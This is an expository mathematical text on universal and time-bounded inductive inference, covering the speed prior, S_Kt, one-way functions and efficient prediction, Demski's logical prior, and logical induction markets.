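Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. S_Kt gives those n bits a weight of at least 2^(−1000)/n², so the total log loss is at most 1,000 + 2 log n. For a million bits, the bound is 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 for a mixture that gives the program weight 2^(−1000) regardless of its running time. The speed prior's bound is 2,040 bits because it counts length twice. If the program needed 2^n steps instead, the S_Kt bound would be n + 1,000 bits, which is worse than assigning each bit probability 1/2.

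For probabilistic sources, Filan and colleagues assume that a polynomial-time program can compute the source's probabilities μ(x) to within a constant factor. They then build a decoder from intervals of width roughly μ(x), as in the proof of the coding theorem, but their decoder prints each bit of x as soon as the input determines it. The length of the shortest input for x exceeds −log μ(x) by at most a constant, and the decoder runs in polynomial time. So S_Kt(x) is at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n and in −log μ(x), and the expected extra log loss, D, grows only like log n.

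If a forecaster who knows μ expects to make L errors, a forecaster who uses S_Kt makes at most 2D + 2√(LD) more on average, with D measured in natural logarithms. For L = 100,000 and D = 100, that is at most 6,525 extra errors.

The same derivation fails for the speed prior because it yields μ(x)² in place of μ(x). On n tosses of a fair coin, the resulting bound allows 2n bits of loss, twice the loss from always predicting 1/2. Filan and colleagues suspected that no bound like the one for S_Kt holds for the speed prior, but left the question open.

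S_Kt is much harder to compute than the speed prior. The first k phases take about k · 2^(k+1) steps. For the speed prior, later phases add at most 2^(−k) in total, so about 2n phases are enough to approximate the weight of an n-bit string. For S_Kt, many long programs may finish as soon as the machine has read them, and their total contribution may shrink only like 1/k. Guaranteeing a good approximation then takes on the order of 2^n phases. Ignoring smaller factors, a 20-bit string takes about 4^20, or a trillion, steps under the speed prior and a number of steps with over 300,000 digits under S_Kt.

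No polynomial-time program closely approximates either prior, and the proof reuses the diagonal construction. If such a program existed for S_Kt, it could be used to compute, in polynomial time, a sequence whose every bit the predictor gets wrong. But the loss bound allows only about log n errors in n bits of a sequence computable in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues point out that M fits the same pattern, since it learns all computable sequences but is not computable.

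These are worst-case results. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, the speed prior's forecasts also take polynomial time to approximate, because the prior's weight on the data never becomes very small. For S_Kt, the guaranteed bound is exponential time. So the speed prior is easier to compute where its guarantee applies, but S_Kt has a guarantee for more sources.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk had instead fixed a polynomial limit on running time and a logarithmic limit on program length in advance, and obtained a polynomial-time predictor for all sources within both limits. Filan and colleagues object that the limits are arbitrary and that the predictor fails to learn sources just beyond them. But by the diagonal argument, any polynomial-time predictor misses some polynomial-time sequences, so the alternative to limits like Vovk's is a slower predictor.

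### Forecasts as bets

This trade-off is easier to see with gamblers in place of forecasters. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at even odds on each bit of a sequence. Let d(x) be the gambler's capital after the bits x. Because the odds are even, what the gambler would gain on one outcome equals the loss on the other, so

d(x) = (d(x0) + d(x1)) / 2.

A function d with this property is a martingale. If ν(x) = d(x)/2^|x|, then ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), so every martingale that starts at 1 corresponds to a probability distribution over sequences. Conversely, a forecaster becomes a gambler by splitting all their capital between 0 and 1 in proportion to their forecast probabilities, with the winning stake doubled. A semimeasure corresponds to a gambler who may also throw money away.

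Laplace's rule gives the string 1111 a probability of 1/5, so a gambler who follows the rule has 16/5, or 3.2 units, after four 1s. On 1010 the probability is 1/30 and the capital falls to 0.53. In general, the log of the capital d(x) is the number of bits in x minus the total log loss. If a gambler has multiplied the initial stake by 2^k, an encoder with the same forecasts could therefore shorten the sequence by about k bits. If the bits come from a fair coin, the expected capital remains 1, so the chance of ever reaching 2^k is at most 2^(−k).

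In betting terms, one gambler dominates another if the first always has at least some fixed positive fraction of the second's capital. The mixture M, converted to bets, dominates every gambler whose capital a program can approximate from below.

In the early 1990s Jack Lutz restricted martingales, which represent betting strategies, to those that a program can compute within a time limit. He used them to define a notion of size for classes of computational problems. A class is negligible if a single time-limited strategy wins without bound on every member. A central result is that one strategy can win without bound wherever any strategy within a given time limit does, but only by using more time.

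A single strategy can cover all gamblers that use at most n^k steps for the nth bet. It lists all programs, and program i joins at round i with a stake of 2^(−i). Each program computes how to split its current capital, and if it doesn't finish within n^k steps, it bets nothing. At round n the combined strategy runs at most n programs for n^k steps each, plus some arithmetic, so it runs in polynomial time with a larger exponent. A gambler's capital can at most double in each round, so joining late reduces program i's capital by a factor of at most 2^i, and the combined strategy always has at least 2^(−2i) of the capital that program i would have had alone. The market in logical induction also starts its traders at staggered times with shrinking stakes.

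The extra time is unavoidable. For any gambler G, a rival can compute G's next bet and stake all its capital on the bit that G bets less on. This takes barely longer than computing G's bet alone. If the sequence consists of those bits, G's capital never rises above 1, while the rival has 2^n units after n bits. If G runs in polynomial time, so does the rival, so no polynomial-time gambler covers all polynomial-time gamblers.

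### Do likely strings have short, fast programs?

The upper bound on computable priors, P(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)), does not limit the running time of the shortest program for x. A stronger version would replace K with the time-bounded complexity K^t, so no efficient prior could give a high probability to a string that has no short, fast program.

Whether this holds depends on how "efficient prior" is defined. The stronger bound holds if a polynomial-time program can compute the prior's cumulative probabilities, a result that Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima (2024) credit to Levin in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*. The case is harder when the prior is defined by a sampler, a polynomial-time program that turns coin tosses into strings and whose output probabilities may be impossible to compute quickly.

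Suppose a sampler uses 1,000 coin tosses and prints x with probability 2^(−100). Then 2^900 of the 2^1000 toss sequences lead to x. Any one of them is a fast description of x, but it is 1,000 bits long. The decoder behind the classical theorem has no time limit, so it can shorten the description to about 100 bits by running the sampler on all 2^1000 sequences.

If the writer and the reader of the description share some random bits, hashing solves the problem. The shared bits select a map from 102-bit numbers to toss records, such that each record is random and any two are independent. On average, four of the 2^102 records lead to x. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that none does is at most 1/4, so a 102-bit number usually suffices, and the reader runs the sampler only once. The measure pK^t is the description length that suffices for at least two thirds of the shared random strings.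 Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022), in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove the general bound for pK^t without any unproven assumption.

Without shared bits, the reader can run the sampler about 2^100 times and collect a list that probably contains x. The description then needs roughly 100 bits to pick x from the list. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time, so the 2^100 runs add about another 100 bits, for a total of about 200. Lu and colleagues obtain this bound for rKt, the version of Kt in which the program may generate its own random bits, and their method also finds the description efficiently. They show that no efficient method improves on the factor of 2 if some pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long random-looking string, cannot be broken much faster than by trying every seed.

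For a sampler that prints an n-bit string with probability δ in polynomial time, the bounds compare as follows.

| Measure | What the program may use | Bound on the description | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Unlimited time | log(1/δ) plus a constant | None |
| pK^t | Polynomial time, shared random bits | log(1/δ) + O(log n) | None |
| rKt | Its own random bits, with log time added to the length | About 2 log(1/δ) + O(log n) | None |
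| K^t | Polynomial time, no random bits | log(1/δ) + O(log n) | Strong hypothesis that efficient programs can do without random bits |
| rK^t | Polynomial time, its own random bits | log(1/δ) + O(log n), for most samples at infinitely many lengths | One-way functions do not exist |

Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved the K^t bound, and Hirahara and colleagues proved the one for rK^t. Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2025) look for the weakest assumptions that would give a theorem for the remaining measures. The weakest goal on their scale shows how far these measures are from a full theorem. It is only to save somewhat more than log n bits when describing an n-bit string that a sampler prints 99 times in 100. The phrase "the usual output of this sampler" would describe such a string in a few words, but a program without random bits cannot run the sampler unless it contains a sequence of coin tosses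 that makes the sampler print the string.

### One-way functions and efficient extrapolation

The last assumption in the table also determines whether efficient prediction is possible in general. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can take an output and find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though private-key encryption and digital signatures depend on them.

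If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators whose output no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such a generator might have a 2,000-bit program and stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and seed together form a single hypothesis, so the universal mixture loses little more than 2,256 bits in total. Although this hypothesis is short and runs fast, an efficient predictor cannot find it in time, so the predictor does hardly better than chance on nearly every bit and loses close to a million bits.

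If one-way functions exist, time-bounded versions of K also break a rule that holds for K, that describing a pair (x, y) takes about as many bits as describing y and then describing x given y. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that the rule fails in general for time-bounded versions. For example, let f be a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings, and let y = f(x) for a random x. The pair takes about n bits, since x determines y, and y alone also takes about n. The rule would then imply that a fast program of a few times log n bits recovers x from y. An attacker could then invert f in polynomial time by trying all programs of that length, which contradicts f being one-way.

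If one-way functions do not exist, efficient extrapolation is possible. Russell Impagliazzo and Levin stated this in 1990 without giving details, and *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives a full proof. The proof starts from Q^t(x), the probability that a universal machine prints x when it runs for t steps on t random bits. The map from those bits to the first part of the output is easy to compute, so without one-way functions an efficient algorithm can usually invert it. Given the data so far, the algorithm chooses nearly at random among the inputs that would have produced them, runs the machine on the chosen input, and outputs what comes next.

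The guarantee resembles the one for M. If t is large enough, a sampler with a d-bit program has weight at least 2^(−O(d)) in Q^t, so the total expected divergence between the sampler's forecasts and those of Q^t is at most of order d, however many symbols arrive. Up to a constant factor, d/(δε²) symbols are therefore enough for the forecast of Q^t to be within ε of the truth at all but a fraction δ of the positions. For d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is on the order of a million symbols.

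The algorithm can fail or take too long on strings whose shortest fast description is far longer than their shortest description with no time limit. Hirahara and Nanashima show that efficient samplers almost never output such strings. Liu and Pass had already proved, in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), that extrapolation is infeasible exactly when K^t, for polynomial t, is mildly hard to compute on average. For quantum sources, *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) derives the hardness of prediction from one-way puzzles. In these puzzles, a quantum program produces a question together with its answer, and even checking an answer may be hard.

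In a later paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) use a stronger assumption to prove a stronger result. They assume that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm, given any x and t, returns a number between K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n). They then construct a predictor for every source with an s-bit program and a time limit t, with no exception for unusual sources. The predictor runs in time polynomial in t. A slower version needs only about s/(ε²δ) rounds, and they prove that even a predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of s/ε² + s/δ rounds.

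The diagonal argument still applies, because these predictors receive the time limit t as input and take longer than t to run. For any fixed t, some slightly slower source defeats them.

The 2025 paper also contains a result that needs no assumption. A source has an efficient predictor for single bits, to a constant accuracy, exactly when fast programs can compress its output block by block to nearly its entropy, using the earlier blocks to compress each new one. Hirahara and Nanashima give an explicit family of polynomial-time algorithms, indexed by an exponent c and the desired accuracy, that contains a successful predictor for every source that any efficient algorithm can predict. The c required depends on the source, and no single value is large enough for every such source.

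## Priors over mathematical sentences built from description length

We can also forecast whether a sentence of arithmetic that nobody has proved or refuted is true, using the theorems found so far as evidence. A program can list all the sentences of arithmetic as φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on. Their truth values form an infinite sequence of bits whose nth bit is 1 if φn is true and 0 if it is false. The most direct way to extend universal induction to mathematics is to apply the universal mixture M, the weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, to this sequence and condition it on the bits for known theorems.

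### Truth values as bits

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes this approach and two problems with it. First, M does not enforce logical relations between the bits. If a sentence has place 40 and its negation has place 95, conditioning M on a 1 in place 40 still leaves some probability for a 1 in place 95. Second, the programs behind M print their output from left to right, but a program that derives theorems finds them in the order of their proofs. It may settle place 95 within a second but search forever for a proof of the sentence in place 40.

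A program that prints pairs, each with a place and a bit, could report theorems in any order, but it may also print a 1 for place 40 and later a 0 for the same place. Demski compares three rules for this case: keep the earliest bit, discard the program, or keep the latest bit. In this order, each rule gives a prior that dominates the one before, and all three priors dominate M. No program can approximate the last prior, which is the broadest. None of the rules enforces logic, because a program can still print a 1 for both a sentence and its negation, which have different places.

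In a post on the LessWrong forum, *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, cousin_it (2018) later argued that these problems might solve themselves, because M would learn every computable regularity in the bits, including rules of logic such as "if A and A→B are provable, so is B". Vanessa Kosoy asked in the comments for a proof. The nearest result she knew of, by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane in 2011, shows that a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns a deterministic rule that governs only some of the bits. But the predictor is given all the earlier bits before it forecasts the next one. Nobody had shown that M gives two future bits the same probability in advance when a rule makes them equal.

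In reply, cousin_it found a simple prior for which the general idea is false. The prior puts half its weight on the hypothesis that all even-numbered bits are 0 and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses, and half on the reverse. The statement "all even-numbered bits are 0" therefore starts with probability 1/2. Suppose every bit of the actual sequence is 0. The first hypothesis gave the first bit a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1, so the statement's probability falls to 1/3. The second bit brings it back to 1/2. The probability alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, although every observation is consistent with the statement. The forecasts don't improve either. Each even-numbered bit gets a probability of 2/3 of being 0 and each odd-numbered bit 3/4, which adds up to one bit of log loss for every two bits observed.

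This can happen because the prior gives the sequence of all 0s probability zero. M gives that sequence a positive probability and learns it. But no program computes the truth values of arithmetic, so M gives the true sequence probability zero, and its success on the 0s doesn't show that it would learn the true sequence. cousin_it expected M to avoid this problem for computable regularities but could not prove it, and marked the post as retracted.

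Scott Garrabrant, another commenter, showed that averaging alone does not guarantee that a mixture will learn a simple pattern. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1 and no program computes the odd-numbered bits. Add to the mixture a hypothesis H that has all the odd-numbered bits right but gives every tenth even-numbered bit a 90 percent chance of being 0. H loses about 3.3 bits on each of these mistakes, but between mistakes it gains about ten bits on any hypothesis that does no better than chance on the odd-numbered bits. H therefore takes over the mixture, which then mispredicts every tenth even-numbered bit forever, even if a rule that predicts all the even-numbered bits also has positive weight. M contains no such H, because no program computes the odd-numbered bits. Garrabrant argued that if M does learn patterns of this kind, it is because of which hypotheses it includes, not how it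 combines them. When told that this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, he answered that it applies only when the prior gives the real world probability zero, as M does in arithmetic.

### Completions of PA have probability zero under M

A completion of PA assigns true or false to every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting PA. Truth in the ordinary whole numbers is one completion, and every other model of PA also determines one. If M gave the set of all completions a positive probability, we could condition M on that set and get a prior that gives every theorem of PA probability 1.

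The lack of a computable completion doesn't rule this out. A fair coin gives each particular infinite sequence probability zero, yet with probability 1 it produces a sequence that no program computes. Levin's *Forbidden Information* describes an artificial theory that, like PA, has no completion that a program can list. Nevertheless, choosing one axiom by coin toss from each pair in a computable list gives a consistent completion of this theory with probability 99 percent.

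For PA, by contrast, the probability is zero. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved this in 1972, and *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) recounts the result. The proof below assumes that PA is consistent and starts from a fact about PA alone. No program can stop on every sentence, answering yes to each provable one and no to each refutable one, even if any answer is allowed on the independent ones. Logicians therefore call the provable and refutable sentences recursively inseparable.

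Suppose a program S separated the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, returning yes for the first kind and no for the second. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program e, runs S on the sentence "e prints 1 when run on its own text", and prints 0 if S returns yes and 1 if S returns no. If S returns yes when D runs on its own text, D prints 0. PA can verify any finished calculation, so it refutes the sentence that D prints 1, and S should have returned no. If S returns no, D prints 1, PA proves the sentence, and S should have returned yes.

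Suppose that a universal monotone machine, fed with coin tosses, prints a completion of PA with some probability q greater than zero. We can cover the successful toss sequences with non-overlapping intervals whose total length is less than 3q/2, where each interval consists of all the sequences with a given beginning. If successful sequences filled at most two thirds of each interval, their total probability would be below q. So there is some beginning s after which the machine prints a completion with probability greater than 2/3.

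For any sentence φn, a program that contains s can run the machine on all continuations of s in parallel until continuations with a total probability above 1/3 have printed the same bit in place n, and then output that bit. The program always halts, because completions have a bit in every place and more than 2/3 of the probability leads to completions. If φn is provable, every completion has a 1 in place n, so only continuations that fail to print a completion can have a 0 there. Their total probability is less than 1/3, so the program outputs 1. If φn is refutable, it outputs 0 for the same reason. The program would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible, so q must be zero.

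Conditioning M on more theorems can't repair this, because a set with probability zero still has probability zero after conditioning on any finite list of facts to which M assigns positive probability. Because M dominates every computable distribution, any prior over truth values that a program can compute, or approximate from below, is certain to conflict with PA somewhere.

### How soon the conflict appears, and what a completion contains

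Bienvenu and Porter prove a stronger statement, which they say is implicit in earlier work by Levin and by Frank Stephan. Given any k, a program can compute a length n such that the length-n beginnings of completions have total probability at most 2^(−k) under M.

The proof uses questions about whether a given program prints 0 or 1 on a given input. Any completion of PA contains an answer to each question, and that answer is right whenever the program prints 0 or 1. The proof constructs a program with a reserved block of 2^(k+1) inputs. The program tracks rising estimates of the probability that M gives answers that agree with what the program has already printed. Whenever the estimate reaches 2^(−k), the program takes an unused input from the block, finds which answer there has more of that probability, and prints the other one. Each such step rules out answers with a total probability of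 at least 2^(−k−1), so there can be at most 2^(k+1) steps and the inputs never run out. After the last step, the estimate stays below 2^(−k). For k = 20, the block has about two million inputs, and M produces an acceptable set of answers with probability less than one in a million.

Levin explains the failure in terms of information. The mutual information of x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), the number of bits saved by describing the two together. No computation can increase the information that x has about y by more than a constant, and adding random bits is very unlikely to increase it by much. Levin proves that any complete set of answers to the n-bit questions has almost n bits of information about the beginning of a particular sequence ρ. One such ρ is the binary expansion of the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is chosen by coin tosses. Random bits have k bits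 of information about ρ with a probability of about 2^(−k).

There is no general way to compute ρ from a completion. Andrei Muchnik observed that only computable sequences can be computed from every completion. Extracting the information also requires knowing the complexity of the answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) gives the general theorem that a set of sequences has probability zero under M exactly when some single sequence has infinite mutual information with every member of the set. The paper also introduces the Independence Postulate, which extends the result from computation and chance to any physical process. In the later formulation, if an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence and k bits of instructions locate another in the physical world,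 the two sequences share at most about n + k bits of information.

Levin uses the postulate against Kurt Gödel's hope that mathematicians could answer every clearly posed yes-or-no question by coming to see new axioms as evident. If the postulate holds, no community of mathematicians can complete PA, however they choose their axioms. But the theorem covers only programs and coin tosses, so someone who believes that mathematical insight is neither can reject the postulate without contradiction. Levin concedes that the postulate can't be proved and compares it to the principle that nobody can generate power from uniform heat.

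### Theories drawn at random

Demski's own prior enforces consistency during sampling. A simple random grammar G generates sentences of first-order logic one symbol at a time, so the probability G(φ) of drawing a sentence φ falls roughly exponentially with its length. The process draws sentences forever, discarding any that contradicts itself or the sentences already kept. The prior probability P(φ) is the probability that φ is eventually kept.

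For example, one toy language has only five sentences: the basic sentences p and q, their negations ¬p and ¬q, and p→q ("if p then q"). Each additional symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, so p and q each have probability 4/13, ¬p and ¬q each have 2/13, and p→q has 1/13.

Suppose the first draw is p. Later draws of ¬p are rejected, and further draws of p change nothing. Three sentences can still settle the truth value of q: q with weight 4, ¬q with weight 2, and p→q with weight 1, since p and p→q imply q. So q comes out true with probability 5/7. Repeating this for every possible first draw gives the following totals.

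| | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| p true | 46.8% | 17.6% |
| p false | 22.2% | 13.4% |

The sentence p→q is the longest and the least likely to be drawn, but it has the highest probability of the five, 82.4 percent, because it also follows from q and from ¬p. Including it in the language raises the probability of q from 2/3 to 69.0 percent and lowers that of p from 2/3 to 64.3 percent.

The same reasoning shows that P respects logic in the full language, which has infinitely many sentences. The process never keeps a refutable sentence. It eventually draws and keeps every provable sentence, because a provable sentence never conflicts with the sentences already kept. If A implies B, every theory that contains A also ends up containing B. With probability 1, the final theory is consistent and complete, meaning that it contains each sentence or its negation.

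A sentence's length sets a lower bound on its probability. If φ doesn't contradict itself, the process may draw it first, so P(φ) is at least G(φ). Likewise, if logic doesn't prove φ, the process may draw ¬φ first, so P(φ) is at most 1 − G(¬φ). There is no upper bound that falls with length, as p→q illustrates. If a universal machine produced the sentences instead of the grammar, the lower bound would be a constant times 2^(−K(φ)).

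Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has positive probability, because the process may draw its axioms first. If there are three axioms and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being drawn, the theory has a probability of at least one in a billion.

Multiplying the chances gives a bound of zero for a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as PA, which has a separate induction axiom for every formula. But Stephen Kleene, and later William Craig and Robert Vaught, showed that if a program can list a theory's axioms and the theory has only infinite models, then some single sentence with extra symbols has exactly the same consequences in the original vocabulary. Demski's language has an unlimited supply of extra symbols, so the process can draw that sentence first. PA therefore has positive probability, and so does ZFC if it is consistent. Alternatively, the process can start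 with all the axioms and reject every draw that conflicts with them. Each sentence φ that the axioms don't refute then has a probability of at least G(φ).

### An approximation without error bounds

The lower bound also makes the prior uncomputable. P(φ) is zero if logic refutes φ and at least G(φ) if it doesn't. A program that computed P(φ) to within a third of G(φ) could tell the two cases apart, but Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every sentence whether logic refutes it.

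A program also cannot approximate P from below. If it could, M would dominate P as a distribution over truth values, and the completions of PA would have positive probability under M, but their probability under M is zero. Demski's prior can give them positive probability only because it is outside the class of priors that M dominates.

P(A) can only be approximated in the limit. Demski estimates it with a sampling procedure that runs in rounds. Round t starts with an empty theory and adds random sentences one at a time, searching for a contradiction for t units of time after each addition. If the search finds one, the procedure removes the latest sentence. The round ends when A or ¬A enters the theory, and the estimate of P(A) is the fraction of rounds that ended with A. Any given contradiction is found once t is large enough, so undetected ones become rare and the estimate converges to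 P(A). As with the estimates of K, there is no way to tell how close it is at any given time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a later series of posts, replaces the random rounds with a deterministic calculation. At stage t, it follows the possible runs of a sampler until the remaining ones have a total probability below 2^(−t).

Before they converge, the estimates can treat a false sentence as unsettled. In the seventeenth century, Marin Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it is not, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole found its factors. The full prior gives the sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" probability zero. In the sampling procedure, while t is too small to find a refutation, the sentence competes with its negation as any unsettled sentence would. Demski presents this as a partial answer to the problem of logical omniscience, which is that a reasoner who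 obeys the laws of probability must already know all the consequences of their beliefs.

### Universal claims and the limits of approximation

Demski admits that the prior does not generalize fully. Even if S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on all turn out to be true, the probability that every x has property S need not approach 1, because another finite theory implies the same instances. In this theory, some collection contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, everything in the collection has S, and something outside it does not. If the universal claim starts with a probability of 2 percent and this rival with 1 percent, the claim cannot rise above 2/3, however many instances we check.

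The rival theory is true only in models with objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, study a condition due to Haim Gaifman that excludes such models. It requires the probability of a universal claim to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n named instances are all true. They combine it with a principle named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, that possible events should not have probability zero. The strong form of this principle gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model. This strong form conflicts with Gaifman's condition when 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only names in the language, because the condition then gives the rival theory probability zero even though the theory has a model.

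Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken Cournot's principle and prove that priors satisfying both conditions exist. The weaker form concerns models in which every false universal claim has a named counterexample. One can build such a prior by going through all sentences in order of length, choosing such a model for each sentence that has one, and giving the models weights that add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. Short sentences that have such models again get a guaranteed minimum probability. But the construction requires knowing which sentences have such models, which no program can determine.

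Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no cleverer recipe would help. Consider sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where a program can check R for any pair. The twin prime conjecture has this form. Suppose a prior respects PA, gives probability 1 to every true sentence of the simpler form "for every x, R(x)", and can be approximated in the limit by a program. If a "for every x there is a y" sentence is false, then for some number n, no y satisfies R(n, y). The sentence "for every y, not R(n, y)" is then true and has the simpler form, so it has probability 1, and the original sentence must have probability 0.

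If every true "for every, there is" sentence had positive probability, a sentence of this form would therefore be true exactly when its probability was positive. The probability is positive exactly when there are a positive threshold and a stage after which the approximation always stays above the threshold. A single formula of the form "there is, for every" would then define truth for all "for every, there is" sentences, but a diagonal argument shows that no such formula exists. So the prior must give some true sentence of this form probability zero.

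Therefore, no prior that respects PA can have all three of these properties: it gives probability 1 to every true universal claim, it gives positive probability to every true sentence of the next form, and a program can approximate it. Demski's prior lacks the first property, and a prior of the kind that Hutter and colleagues describe lacks the third. In the language of arithmetic, once the axioms have probability 1 under a prior of this second kind, so does every correct calculation. Applying Gaifman's condition to one quantifier after another then gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

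### Frequencies among unproved sentences

Most practical uncertainty in mathematics concerns sentences that a long enough calculation would settle. For example, PA proves or refutes the sentence "the digit of π in place 10^1,000,000 is a 7", so every prior that gives theorems probability 1 gives this sentence a probability of 0 or 1. A person who can't carry out the calculation would give it about 10 percent, because roughly a tenth of the known digits are 7s and nobody knows a quick way to compute the distant ones.

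Demski's sampling procedure may also give 10 percent. If the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" are equally likely to be drawn, and a quick check rules out accepting any two of them together, each gets a tenth by symmetry. But the procedure would give the same answer for a computable sequence in which half of the known digits are 7s. If the notation writes 7 as 0 followed by seven successor symbols, the sentence about 7 is longer than the one about 0, so it gets less than a tenth even for π.

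Knowing more digits does not help, because the known digits neither exclude any of the ten sentences nor change their chances of being drawn. A random theory could include a statistical law as a sentence, for example that a tenth of the first 10^k digits are 7s, but this sentence is compatible with every value of any one digit until nearly all the others are fixed. In a mixture over sources, a hypothesis that gives 7 a probability of 10 percent at each position can gain weight as the digits arrive, even though it never predicts a digit with certainty. A sentence in a random theory cannot gain weight this way, because it is kept or rejected according to its consistency with the other sentences, regardless of how well it forecast earlier ones.

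## A market of polynomial-time traders and the weights they start with

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecaster for mathematical truths in which forecasting rules bet on their forecasts and gain influence from their record. The forecaster's probability for a sentence is the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Programs called traders buy and sell these shares, and the forecaster searches for prices at which no trader can make unlimited profits from a limited risk. The algorithm gives each trader a weight in advance, much as the universal mixture does with its hypotheses, so we can ask whether description length limits these weights too.

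### Shares in sentences

On each day n of the market, the forecaster publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A separate program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of theorems of some theory Γ. For PA, the list on day n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a rule that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. These numbers may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in an order. The trader's program must write out the rule for day n in time polynomial in n.

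The definition values a trader's holdings in every plausible world, because some sentences are never proved or refuted and shares in them never pay out. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that agrees with the theorems published so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the holdings are worth $3 in worlds where the conjecture is true and $4 in worlds where it is false, so the trader gains 53 cents or $1.53. Before then, worlds where 1 + 1 = 2 is false are also plausible, and in the worst of them the trader is down $6.47.

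A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk 50 cents a day until the theorem appeared and gain 50 cents a day without risk from then on. A trader can also exploit the market using sentences that are never settled. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the process has published "φ or ψ" they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

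The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes a classical standard of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who held that a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can offer bets that guarantee the person a loss. Yuan (2016) points out in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that this standard is too strict for anyone who does not know all the consequences of their beliefs. The criterion limits the bookmaker's computing time and lets the forecaster lose any finite amount.

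### What the traders enforce

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) give a shorter account of the theory in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They list twelve properties that a good mathematical forecaster should have. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. To prove that inductors have a property, one describes a trader that would exploit any market without it.

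Every price converges. If the price of φ kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, because a trader could profit from any lasting violation.

If a polynomial-time program writes down a sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, the price of φn on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. This property is called provability induction. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. The price of φn can therefore be close to 1 long before the deductive process reaches its proof.

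The market also handles distant digits of π in a way that the random theories of Demski's prior could not. A trader can buy shares of "the nth digit of π is a 7" whenever they cost 9 cents or less, pausing while too many of its purchases are unsettled. If one purchase in ten pays a dollar in the long run, the trader gains at least a cent per share on average. Other traders can sell when the price is above 11 cents. The price therefore approaches 10 cents, as long as no rule available to the traders picks out digits where 7s are more or less common. For a sequence in which half the digits were 7s, the same kind of trader would move the price to 50 cents.

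### From a list of programs to a set of prices

No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore lists pairs, each consisting of a Turing machine and a polynomial that limits its running time. Entry k joins the market on day k. On each day n from then on, the algorithm runs the kth machine for at most the number of steps that the kth polynomial allows for n. If the machine does not produce a valid trading rule within that limit, entry k makes no trade that day. Every entry thus runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time trader appears in the list with a polynomial large enough to let it finish.

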